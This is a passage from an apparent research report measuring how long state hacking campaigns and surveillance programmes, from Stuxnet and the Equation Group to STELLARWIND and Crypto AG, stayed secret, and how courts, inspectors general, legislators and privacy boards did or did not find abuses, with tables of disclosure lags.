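The table gives the dates for the main campaigns. The start date is that of the earliest reasonably firm evidence of activity, and the lag is the calendar year of publication minus the calendar year of the start.

| Campaign | Start | Outsiders found it | Publication | Lag in years |
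|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | November 2007 | June 2010 | July 2010 | 3 |
| Flame | about 2008 | May 2012 | May 2012 | 4 |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | early 2023 | June 2023 | 4 |
| Regin | 2008 | early 2009 | November 2014 | 6 |
| Longhorn, or the Lamberts | 2011 | 2014 | April 2017 | 6 |
| APT1 | 2006 | not known | February 2013 | 7 |
| Equation Group | 2001 | about 2014 | February 2015 | 14 |
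| fast16 | August 2005 | 2019 | April 2026 | 21 |

Several programmes may have started earlier. Equation Group activity may go back to 1996, some Regin files carry dates from 2003, and Symantec saw signs of Longhorn activity from 2007. Kaspersky came across Flame, a large spying tool found mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, while looking for a different piece of malware.

Longhorn is Symantec's name for a hacking group that Kaspersky calls the Lamberts. Symantec had followed the group since 2014 without being able to identify it. When WikiLeaks published the CIA's files in March 2017, the dates of changes to one of the agency's tools matched the dates of changes to Longhorn's malware. Symantec published the connection a month later. The company had recorded 40 targets in at least 16 countries, so both the leak and Symantec's records were needed to establish who the hackers were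 and where they had been working.

The time between discovery and publication ranges from a few days for Flame to about seven years for fast16. For Regin, nearly all of the known lag came after an outsider had the tool, so faster detection would have made little difference. A company that understood the tool and was willing to publish in 2009 could have cut the lag to about a year.

### Chinese reports about the NSA

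Chinese companies and agencies can examine attacks on Chinese victims, and they have become much more willing to publish what they find. The most convincing of their reports came from Pangu Lab, a research company, in February 2022. Its researchers had found an advanced implant on a Chinese computer in 2013 but could not fully test it, because activating it required the attacker's secret key. The key later appeared in the Shadow Brokers' files. Pangu Lab named the implant Bvp47 and attributed it to the Equation Group, nine years after finding it.

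Later that year Chinese investigators accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They said the attackers kept American office hours and took American public holidays off. Mandiant had used similar evidence about habits and locations against Unit 61398. Such evidence is easy to fake in principle, though faking it consistently for years would take discipline.

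China's accusations in 2025 were more specific than earlier ones but harder to check. In April, police in Harbin accused three people they named as NSA employees of attacking the computers of the Asian Winter Games in February, and offered a reward for information about them. In October, China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had spent years breaking into the national time centre in Xi'an, starting with employees' phones in March 2022, and had used 42 tools. By these accounts, the attack on the games became public after about two months, and the one on the time centre about three and a half years after it began.

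The NSA has the means and the motive for such operations, so the charges are not implausible. But the Chinese authorities released few of the files that outsiders would need to test them, and were answering similar American accusations at the time. With fast16, by contrast, anyone with the skill could analyse the sample. An independent researcher writing on Reversemode (2026) did so for the part that altered physics simulations, and called it "plausible" that Iran had been using the software it targeted. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) goes beyond the evidence when it states that fast16 was deployed against Iran. SentinelOne had established only what the malware did, which programs it might have targeted, and that Iran had used one of those programs.

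### How long flaws and intruders go unnoticed

In March 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of how long zero-days stay secret. They used a private collection, rarely open to researchers, of more than 200 flaws and exploits from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times (2017) reported that about 40 per cent of the flaws were still unknown to the public.

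The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter survived for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or more, and that neither the seriousness of a flaw nor the popularity of the software predicted how long it lasted. Outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of the collection in a given year, and at a constant rate they would need about 12 years to find half of it.

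These figures suggest that waiting for somebody else to find the same flaw is a slow way to learn of a state's tools. The evidence is limited, however, because the collection is small and may be unusual. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* also counts a flaw as rediscovered only when somebody finds it independently and discloses it. This leaves out any flaw that a foreign agency found and kept secret, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* identifies as the question critics of secrecy care about most. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits, told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience the average life was closer to one year and the maximum three.

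A flaw can also last for more or less time than the operation that uses it, so dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before the victim finds out, is a more direct measure. Mandiant, now owned by Google, publishes this figure every year from its own investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 2015 the median was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel.

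The overall median of 14 days understates how long state hackers go undetected, because many of the cases are criminal, and a gang that encrypts a company's files reveals itself when it demands a ransom. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. Intruders using an implant called BRICKSTORM, which researchers associate with Chinese spies, stayed for nearly 400 days. They hid in devices such as routers and remote-access systems, which usually can't run security software. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time the victims noticed, they could no longer see how the intruders had got in.

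Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of all cases, and an outside organisation told them in 34 per cent. In most of the rest, they presumably heard from the attackers. Mandiant's figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found, and they measure the time until the victim knows, not until the public does. APT1, for example, stayed in each victim's network for about a year on average, but Mandiant published its report seven years after the first known intrusion.

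### Whose hacking gets reported

Security companies see only the victims they can reach and publish only some of what they find. *A tale of two cybers* (2021), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, tested how this affects the public record by comparing about a decade of reports by security companies with those of independent research centres. The companies seldom wrote about attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and exile groups, although the research centres had documented many.

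They offer a commercial explanation. A human rights group cannot pay for high-end protection, so companies have less reason to look at its computers. Public reports also serve as advertising, and a report on a skilled attack against a bank or defence contractor is more likely to impress future customers than one on a crude attack against an exiled dissident. Scholars who rely on company reports will therefore underestimate how much states use hacking against their critics. Deibert has an interest in this result because he directs the Citizen Lab, one of the independent centres in the comparison, but anyone can check it against the published reports.

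This bias matters for detecting misuse. Most people expect spies to hack foreign ministries, but a government that hacks a journalist may be breaking its own public promises. Security companies sometimes find such victims. Kaspersky's list of the Equation Group's targets includes the mass media and Islamic activists and scholars, but only as categories, without naming the victims or explaining why they were chosen.

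National loyalty is a second source of bias. Russian and Chinese companies have written much more about American hacking than American companies have, and American companies have concentrated on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Part of the difference also comes from where their customers are. Kaspersky sold widely in Russia and the Middle East, where American intelligence had many of its targets. An American company with few customers there would have seen much less.

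There are exceptions in both directions. Symantec, an American company, did some of the most important work on Stuxnet, Regin and Longhorn, and SentinelOne exposed fast16. Kaspersky has reported on Russian-speaking spies. Still, Prins's remarks about Regin show that some companies do consider whose operation they are looking at. Kaspersky's report on Triangulation came out on the same day as the FSB's accusation, which suggests that somebody co-ordinated the two. This is a reason to ask what Kaspersky has found but not published, but not to doubt its technical findings, since Apple fixed the flaws it reported.

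### The dispute over Slingshot

In March 2018 Kaspersky described Slingshot, a spying campaign that had been running since 2012. The attackers got into computers through routers, and Kaspersky found about 100 victims, mostly in the Middle East and Africa. It did not say who was responsible. Less than two weeks later American officials, speaking anonymously, told CyberScoop that Slingshot was a US military operation against members of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, who often used internet cafés. They said the exposure had deprived the military of a valuable source and could put soldiers' lives at risk.

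The officials' complaint has some merit. If they were right about the targets, Kaspersky had warned terrorists, during the operation, that their computers were infected. A company cannot easily undo the damage if a campaign it exposes turns out to be one most people would support.

Kaspersky replied that it did not know who was behind Slingshot and that its products detect malware whatever its origin. Security companies usually give this answer, and there are good practical reasons for it. Code rarely shows who the targets are, so a company that agreed to ignore friendly governments' tools would have to trust every claim that a tool was friendly. It would also leave its customers exposed if others stole or copied the tool, as later happened with Coruna.

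Google has tried a middle course, publishing the flaws that hackers used so that software makers could fix them, but not saying who the hackers were or whom they had targeted. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that a hacking campaign Google had stopped this way, by exposing 11 zero-days, was a Western government's counterterrorism operation. This approach protects computer users, but it withholds the details that outsiders would need to tell whether a government has misused its tools.

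### The Citizen Lab

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, looks for the victims that companies neglect. It examines the phones and computers of activists and journalists for free and publishes what it finds. In 2009 its researchers helped uncover GhostNet, a spying network that had infected computers in the Dalai Lama's offices. Since then, much of its work has been on spyware that private companies sell to governments.

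Security companies have adopted some of the methods that researchers developed for people who could not pay for help. In 2021 Citizen Lab found an exploit called FORCEDENTRY by going through the message files on a Saudi activist's iPhone. Two years later, when Kaspersky investigated an attack on itself, its researchers looked in the same folders because they knew of that discovery. They also searched phone backups with a free tool developed by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, according to Menos Fios.

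The Citizen Lab's cases also come closer than most company reports to showing how a government used its tools. In January 2025 WhatsApp, which had been working with the Citizen Lab, warned roughly 90 people that they had been targeted with spyware made by Paragon, an Israeli company. Several worked in Italy as journalists or for migrant rescue groups. In June an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used the spyware on some of the activists, with official authorisation. A week later the Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that the phones of two journalists, one of them Italian, had been infected. It could not identify the government responsible.

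The Citizen Lab and WhatsApp can expose only some state hacking. The Citizen Lab has a small staff and depends on people who suspect they are being watched and are willing to hand over a phone. WhatsApp could warn its users because the attack passed through its own system, and few other organisations can see as much. Neither the lab nor WhatsApp can detect a government copying messages from a cable or searching data it already holds.

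## Did official overseers find abuses before outsiders did?

Since 2001, American overseers have several times known of abuses years before the public did. Usually the government itself had told them, and secrecy rules kept them from telling anyone else. Overseers include courts, legislative committees, review boards and inspectors general, the watchdogs who work inside government departments. They have the legal power to get an agency's internal records, which someone has to see to find out how the agency searches the data it already holds.

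### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways Congress watches government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, it looks for violations itself by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and responds when they do. They thought Congress mostly used fire alarms, which suit busy politicians because other people do the watching.

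People can raise an alarm only if they can tell that something is wrong. Unlike a farmer whose subsidy doesn't arrive, someone whose phone number the NSA looks up doesn't notice. Loch Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003) applies the distinction between alarms and patrols to intelligence. Johnson, who had worked for the Church Committee, found that outside alarms were rare because few interest groups follow intelligence and secrecy hampers journalists. The intelligence committees therefore had to rely on patrols. He counted only about three years of alarm-driven investigation between 1975 and 2003.

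Congress's intelligence committees missed the biggest scandal of that period, the Iran-Contra affair. In the mid-1980s, White House staff secretly supported rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had restricted such aid, partly with money from arms sales to Iran. Committee leaders heard rumours, asked the staff about them face to face and believed their denials. A Lebanese magazine broke the story of the arms sales in 1986. Johnson advised later overseers to question suspects under oath and still check their answers.

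Zegart (2011), in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, blames weak oversight on what members of Congress need to do to win elections. Work on an intelligence committee brings no money to a member's district, and members can't tell voters about it. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. The House committee also limited how long members could serve, so most left around the time they had learned the subject. One congressional aide estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

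### The court and the call records

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began authorising the NSA's bulk collection of American call records. The main safeguard was that the NSA could search the records for a number only if it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion", based on specific facts, that the number was linked to a terrorist group named in the court's order. According to the U.S. government's *Report of the United States* (2013), the NSA itself decided which numbers met this test.

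The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and its computers compared the list with the new records every day. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which the NSA had approved 1,935, about one in nine. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) found that the agency had been breaking the rule daily since the collection began.

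The court had not known this because the NSA had reported the opposite. In August 2006 an agency lawyer wrote in a draft description that every foreign number on the list had passed the test. He asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected it. The NSA repeated the description in its reports up to December 2008.

The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) describes how the department discovered the mistake. On 9 January 2009 some of its lawyers attended an NSA briefing on the call records and learned how the list worked. They e-mailed the agency that day to confirm their understanding. The NSA replied on 14 January, and the government told the court the next day. This was oversight of a sort, but the executive branch's own lawyers carried it out, and the violations had by then gone on for more than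 two and a half years.

The alert list was one of several problems. The government had already told the court in October 2008 that 31 analysts had searched the records for 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers that April, without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software, but between December and January two analysts searched for another 280. In February 2009 the agency's own review found a second automated tool that had been operating in breach of the rule since 2006. According to Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV*, the government told the court each time that it had dealt with the problem.

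NSA staff had apparently believed that the rule applied only to data the agency had already archived. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". He noted that nobody at the NSA had fully understood how the system worked, and concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The court relied heavily on the government to monitor itself, and he no longer had confidence that the government was doing so. On 2 March he let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search, except when lives were in immediate danger.

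Homan and Kincaid (2014) report that the NSA's review also found that the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to see some of the data, against the rules. The court restored the NSA's power to approve searches in September 2009. That month the NSA told the court about several more cases of mishandled data.

The ACLU's *DOJ Release of Documents to Intelligence and Judiciary Committees* (2013) shows that Congress's intelligence and judiciary committees received Walton's order three days after he signed it. The government did not release the order publicly until 10 September 2013, in a lawsuit brought by the ACLU and EFF, after the Snowden leak had made the programme public. That was four and a half years after the order and more than seven years after the first violations.

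A similar case followed in May 2011, when the government told the court that the NSA's collection of internet traffic in transit was picking up messages between people inside the United States. The court estimated that the NSA collected tens of thousands of these messages a year. In October Judge John Bates ruled that the NSA's handling of this material violated the Constitution. He complained that this was the third time in under three years that the government had admitted to seriously misdescribing a major programme. The NSA changed its procedures within weeks, but the public could not read the ruling until August 2013.

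### Inspectors general and internal complaints

Inspectors general can read an agency's files and question its staff, but only if they know what to look for. The NSA's own inspector general did not learn of STELLARWIND until August 2002, ten months after it began.

The Intelligence Community inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* came out in July 2009 because a law passed a year earlier required it. Congress had acted after the New York Times revealed the eavesdropping, so the review was a response to press exposure. According to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009), the inspectors interviewed more than 200 people. Several of the most important witnesses refused to talk to them, including David Addington, who had written Bush's authorisations, and John Yoo, who had written legal opinions supporting them.

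The inspectors' review found that the programme had received too little legal scrutiny at the start and that its value was unclear. They covered the bulk collection of phone and e-mail records only in a classified version, part of which was released in 2015 after the New York Times sued for it.

The cases of two NSA employees show what could happen to people who raised an alarm from inside. William Binney, a mathematician, had worked at the agency for more than 30 years and helped design ThinThread, a system that sorted intercepted data and encrypted Americans' identities. The NSA instead chose Trailblazer, a much more expensive project. After the 11 September attacks, Binney heard that the agency was using part of his design on Americans' records without the encryption. He retired at the end of October 2001.

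Binney told Diane Roark, who monitored the NSA for the House intelligence committee, about the surveillance programme. She went to the committee's leaders, but the White House had already briefed them and they did not try to stop the programme. In September 2002 Binney, Roark and two of his former colleagues sent the Defense Department's inspector general a written complaint about waste on Trailblazer. It did not mention the legality of the surveillance.

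Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the inspectors evidence. He had also questioned the surveillance internally, and says an agency lawyer told him it was legal and the White House had approved it. The inspector general's December 2004 report largely supported the complaint about waste. The department classified the report, and a heavily redacted version came out in 2011.

In 2007 FBI agents looking for the New York Times' sources searched the homes of all four complainants, and later Drake's. Prosecutors never charged the four. Drake had talked to a Baltimore Sun reporter about Trailblazer, and in April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences that carried up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed in June 2011, when he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a computer. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office,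 later alleged that the office had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department.

Internal complaints failed mainly because they went to people who had approved the surveillance or already accepted it. Drake's prosecution then gave other employees a strong reason to avoid complaining internally. Snowden has said the prosecution influenced his decision to go to journalists.

### Legislators who knew

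A few members of Congress knew about STELLARWIND within weeks of its start. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, attended a briefing in July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. He said he could not properly assess the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He put a copy in a safe and released it in December 2005, after the New York Times article.

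Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the same committee, tried to warn the public about the call-records programme without describing it. On 26 May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Senator Mark Udall gave similar warnings. The New York Times sued that year to obtain the secret interpretation and lost in 2012.

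The warnings did not expose the programme, because careful listeners could tell that something was wrong but not what it was. They did lead to one official admission in July 2012, when the office of the director of national intelligence, at Wyden's request, declassified a statement that the surveillance court had at least once found some of the government's collection unconstitutional. The finding was in Bates's ruling, but the statement omitted which messages the NSA had collected and how many.

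Wyden's best-known attempt was his question to James Clapper in March 2013 about data on millions of Americans. His office had sent Clapper the question the day before, and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer. Wyden knew the answer was false but did not say so in public until the Guardian published the Verizon order almost three months later.

Wyden could have spoken about the programme in a Senate debate without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the Senate can punish or expel a member who reveals secrets, and Wyden would probably have lost his seat on the committee. The Senate's rules also let the committee ask the full Senate to publish secrets over the president's objection, but Wyden needed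 a majority for that, and most of his colleagues supported the programme.

### A Dutch committee that published

Overseers can find and publish breaches themselves. The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) has access to the services' files and staff and publishes its reports, with secret annexes where necessary. In 2011 it reported that the military intelligence service was looking through intercepted radio and satellite messages to identify possible new targets, which the law did not allow.

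The committee also found that the service often failed to record properly why it had selected a person or organisation, and in those cases the committee could not judge whether the selection was lawful. The public learned of the breach from an overseer, almost two years before the Snowden leak. The report described the method but did not name the targets. The Netherlands replaced the law with a new act that took effect in May 2018.

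Britain's inspectors were less successful. MI5, the domestic security service, told them in February 2019 that it had been breaking the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. A tribunal later found serious failings since late 2014. The home secretary told Parliament in May 2019 that there was a problem, and a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty brought out the details the following month.

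| Breach | Began | Overseer learned | Who found or reported it | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA searches of call records | May 2006 | January 2009 | Justice Department lawyers | September 2013 |
| NSA collection of domestic messages | by 2008 | May 2011 | the government | August 2013 |
| Dutch searches of intercepted traffic | not known | 2011 | the review committee | 2011 |
| MI5's handling of intercepted data | by late 2014 | February 2019 | MI5 | May 2019 |

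National overseers also have trouble following data across borders. In 2018 the Dutch committee and its counterparts in Belgium, Denmark, Norway and Switzerland warned that intelligence services were exchanging more and more data, while their overseers could not share secret information with one another. The overseers of a frontier AI club would face the same problem if each could examine only its own government's use of the shared system.

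### What the privacy board added

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programmes. Congress established it in its present form in 2007, but it did not have enough members to operate until August 2012. Its chairman, David Medine, took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the first Snowden story. The call-records programme therefore ran for most of its existence without a working board to examine it.

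After the leak, 13 senators, the House minority leader and President Obama asked the board to investigate. It reported on 23 January 2014. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, sets out four reasons why Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme:

- the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them;
- they could not all be "relevant" to an investigation, as the law required, unless the word lost its meaning;
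- the law covered records that a company already had, whereas the phone companies had to hand over new ones every day;
- the law let the FBI obtain records, but not the NSA.

The board also concluded that the programme broke a separate law on the privacy of customer records. It saw no evidence of bad faith and attributed the violations of the court's rules to the system's size and complexity. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the legal analysis and did not want to end the programme before a replacement was ready.

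Journalists already had the Verizon order, but the board could also read the court's classified opinions and the inspectors general's reports, question officials and watch a demonstration of the system. Its conclusion that the programme had been of little use carried weight because it had seen the secret evidence offered in the programme's favour. The board could not order the NSA to stop, and Obama did not follow its advice to end the collection at once, though he required a judge to approve each number before the NSA searched for it. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the board's reading of Section 215, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

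The board did not always side with the critics. In July 2014 it judged the core of the NSA's collection from American internet companies, which includes PRISM, to be lawful and valuable. An overseer with access to the files can clear a programme as well as condemn it, and outsiders have more reason to believe a favourable judgement from the board than from the NSA.

### The case for quiet correction

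Defenders of the oversight system argue that it worked in 2009 without publicity. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501* said that the NSA had discovered the violations, reported them to the court and Congress, and resolved them four years earlier. This is mostly fair, although the Justice Department's lawyers, not the NSA, recognised the problem with the alert list. The court restricted the searches within seven weeks of learning about the problem.

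Wyden and Udall had a similar success in 2011, when they pressed the intelligence agencies for evidence that bulk collection of internet metadata was useful. The agencies could not provide it, and the NSA closed the programme that year. Zegart adds that officials sometimes drop a plan because they fear having to explain it to Congress. Outsiders cannot see this, so the public record probably makes overseers look less effective than they are.

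The programme that replaced the bulk collection of call records is perhaps the best example. With a court's approval, the NSA could obtain the records of a suspect's contacts and of those people's contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020) says that the agency sent the court about a dozen notices of errors from 2016 onwards. The NSA repeatedly found faulty data from the phone companies, deleted everything it had collected, and suspended the programme in early 2019. The board found no deliberate abuse, but it also found that the programme had contributed to only 15 intelligence reports in four years, although the NSA had collected more than 434 million records in 2018 alone.

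This argument is strong for violations of an agency's rules but much weaker when the programme itself may be illegal. In 2009 Walton examined whether the NSA was following the court's orders, but he did not reconsider whether Section 215 allowed the collection at all. The court had heard only the government's side, and it did not publish or even write a full explanation of its legal reasoning until August 2013, seven years after its first order. The serious challenges to the law came only after the leak, from the privacy board and the appeals court.

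### American overseers since January 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer open investigations or issue reports in its own name.

Felten and LeBlanc sued. Judge Walton, who had written the 2009 order on the call records, ruled on 21 May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. He reasoned that Congress had meant the board to be independent, which it could not be if the president could remove members at will. That summer an appeals court suspended his ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

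On 24 January 2025 the White House also dismissed about 17 inspectors general by e-mail. They included Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had previously held the same post at the NSA. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but he gave neither. Storch and seven others sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight because the president could dismiss them again after giving the required notice.

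## How long did the secrets last, and which cases are missing from the record?

Across 23 surveillance programmes, hacking campaigns and tools, the median time from start to first credible report was seven years, with a range of three to 30 years. The true median is probably higher, because the count includes only cases that have been exposed. The 23 include Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought in 1970, and Britain's bulk collection of communications data under a 1984 telecommunications law.

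The lags below are in whole years. Where the starting month is uncertain, the lag is the difference between the calendar years. Documentary proof means papers or files from inside the responsible agency, so malware from a victim's computer does not count.

| Programme | Start | First credible report | Documentary proof | Acknowledgement | Route | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Aug 1945 | Aug 1975 | Nov 1975 | Nov 1975, by the Senate | inquiry | 30 |
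| HTLINGUAL | 1952 | June 1975 | June 1975 | June 1975 | inquiry | 23 |
| COINTELPRO | Mar 1956 | Dec 1973 | Dec 1973 | Dec 1973 | release | 18 |
| ECHELON | 1966 | Aug 1988 | Aug 2015 | none by the US or Britain | insider | 22 |
| US Army surveillance of protesters | 1966 | Jan 1970 | by 1971 | by 1971 | insider | 4 |
| CIA operation against the anti-war movement | Aug 1967 | Dec 1974 | June 1975 | June 1975 | insider | 7 |
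| MINARET | Oct 1967 | Oct 1975 | Oct 1975 | Oct 1975 | inquiry | 8 |
| Crypto AG | June 1970 | Dec 1995 | Feb 2020 | none by the US or Germany | insider | 25 |
| British bulk communications data | 1998 | Nov 2015 | Nov 2015 | Nov 2015 | release | 17 |
| Equation Group | 2001 | Feb 2015 | Aug 2016 | none | detection | 14 |
| STELLARWIND: eavesdropping | Oct 2001 | Dec 2005 | June 2013 | Dec 2005 | insider | 4 |
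| STELLARWIND: call records | Oct 2001 | May 2006 | June 2013 | June 2013 | insider | 5 |
| STELLARWIND: internet metadata | Oct 2001 | Dec 2008 | June 2013 | June 2013 | insider | 7 |
| fast16 | Aug 2005 | Apr 2026 | none | none | detection | 21 |
| APT1 | 2006 | Feb 2013 | none | none | detection | 7 |
| PRISM | Sept 2007 | June 2013 | June 2013 | June 2013 | insider | 6 |
| Stuxnet | Nov 2007 | July 2010 | none | none | detection | 3 |
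| Flame | 2008 | May 2012 | none | none | detection | 4 |
| Regin | 2008 | Nov 2014 | none | none | detection | 6 |
| CIA hacking tools (Longhorn, Vault 7) | 2011 | Mar 2017 | Mar 2017 | 2020, at a trial | insider | 6 |
| NSA "Eternal" exploits | about 2012 | Jan 2017 | Apr 2017 | none | theft | 5 |
| Slingshot | 2012 | Mar 2018 | none | none | detection | 6 |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | June 2023 | none | none | detection | 4 |

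Some of these entries rest on judgement. Hersh never named his source for the CIA's operation against the anti-war movement, but it was most likely an insider. Schulte's leak of the CIA's hacking tools counts as an insider disclosure. He stole the tools, but his job gave him access to what he leaked, as Snowden's did. The Chinese government's 2025 accusations against the NSA are left out because outsiders cannot check them.

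### Which routes were fast, and what they revealed

| Route | Cases | Median lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and publication | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Insider disclosure | 9 | 6 | 4 to 25 |
| Detection by victims or security companies | 8 | 6 | 3 to 21 |
| Voluntary release | 2 | 17.5 | 17 to 18 |
| Official inquiry | 3 | 23 | 8 to 30 |
| Rival state | 0 | none | none |

Only the figures for insiders and for detection rest on more than three cases. The nine insider cases are not all independent, because three are parts of STELLARWIND. If STELLARWIND is counted once, with the lag of its first part, the insider median is still six years and the overall median is still seven.

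The figure for official inquiries makes them look slower than they are. All three cases date from 1975, when Congress and the president first investigated the intelligence agencies seriously. The Church Committee received its lead on SHAMROCK in May, and the New York Times had the story by the end of August. It took 30 years for anyone to start looking, and they did so only because of earlier leaks about the Army, the FBI and the CIA.

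Governments released information late and under pressure. The FBI gave Stern its COINTELPRO papers only after he sued, and Britain made its admission after two years of argument about Snowden's documents.

Official inquiries revealed the most about how agencies had used their powers, though Stern's papers also described what the FBI had done to particular groups. Insiders mostly explained how a system worked and how much it collected. Security companies could usually list some victims but could only guess why the hackers had chosen them, and the stolen NSA exploits showed little except that they worked. Insiders and detection by security companies, the two routes with the best evidence of short delays before exposure, therefore revealed less about misuse, because identifying misuse requires knowing the target and the purpose.

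In at least six of the 23 cases, one route began the exposure and another completed it. Journalists with inside sources reported on the Army's surveillance, the CIA's anti-war operation and the CIA's mail opening, and official inquiries later supplied the evidence. Burglars found the word COINTELPRO, and documents released after a records request showed what it meant. Kaspersky described the Equation Group from its malware 18 months before the Shadow Brokers published some of the group's tools. Symantec had been tracking Longhorn for three years when Schulte's leak showed that it belonged to the CIA.

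Thirteen of the programmes involved surveillance rather than hacking. Five of those, all from the American disclosures of the 1970s, had ended before the first credible report, and their median lag was 18 years. The median lag for the eight that were still running was 6.5 years. It is harder to tell whether a hacking campaign has ended, because the hackers may just have changed their tools.

### Crypto AG

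Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic, military and intelligence messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) told the story in the Washington Post, based on an internal CIA history and a German one. The newspaper's joint investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF took more than two years, according to the Crypto Museum, a Dutch website on the history of cipher machines whose founders took part in it.

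The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, made his first agreement with American intelligence in 1951, over dinner at a Washington club with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker. Hagelin promised to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their names behind shell companies. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article, gives these details.

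The company made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everybody else. A weakened machine appeared to produce an endless stream of random characters, but the stream repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. According to the BND's history, a weakness had to pass the usual statistical tests and look like a mistake if anybody found it. At times in the 1980s, these machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded.

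Outsiders had several chances to work this out:

- Friedman left his papers, including his letters to Hagelin, to a military college in Virginia, and some of them became public in the 1970s.
- In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines.
- In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. A company adviser who was secretly working with the CIA told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler instead, and they went on buying.
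- In 1986 President Reagan described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin discotheque in such detail that other governments could tell the United States had read them.

Iran, which knew that Libya used the same machines, arrested Hans Buehler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992. Buehler knew nothing about the scheme. Iran freed him after nine months for $1 million, which the BND secretly paid. He then told Swiss journalists what he suspected, and in 1994 he appeared on television with Frutiger, whose face was hidden in the broadcast. The company's chief executive went on television to deny charges he knew to be true. According to the CIA's history, his performance "may have saved the program".

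In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA officials posing as consultants had met Crypto's executives in the 1970s. The officials had given their real names, and an employee had kept notes. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost at once. The BND had sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993, fearing exposure, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

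The best exposure date for Crypto AG is December 1995, 25 years after the purchase. By then a newspaper had named the company and the agency and drawn on notes from inside the firm, much as Campbell had with ECHELON. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, likewise wrote that people had long known about the rigged machines and that only the documents in the 2020 story were new. The case for 2020 is that until then nobody outside the company could show who owned it, and many customers plainly did not believe the earlier reports. Using 2020 would double the lag to 50 years but leave the median for all 23 programmes at seven.

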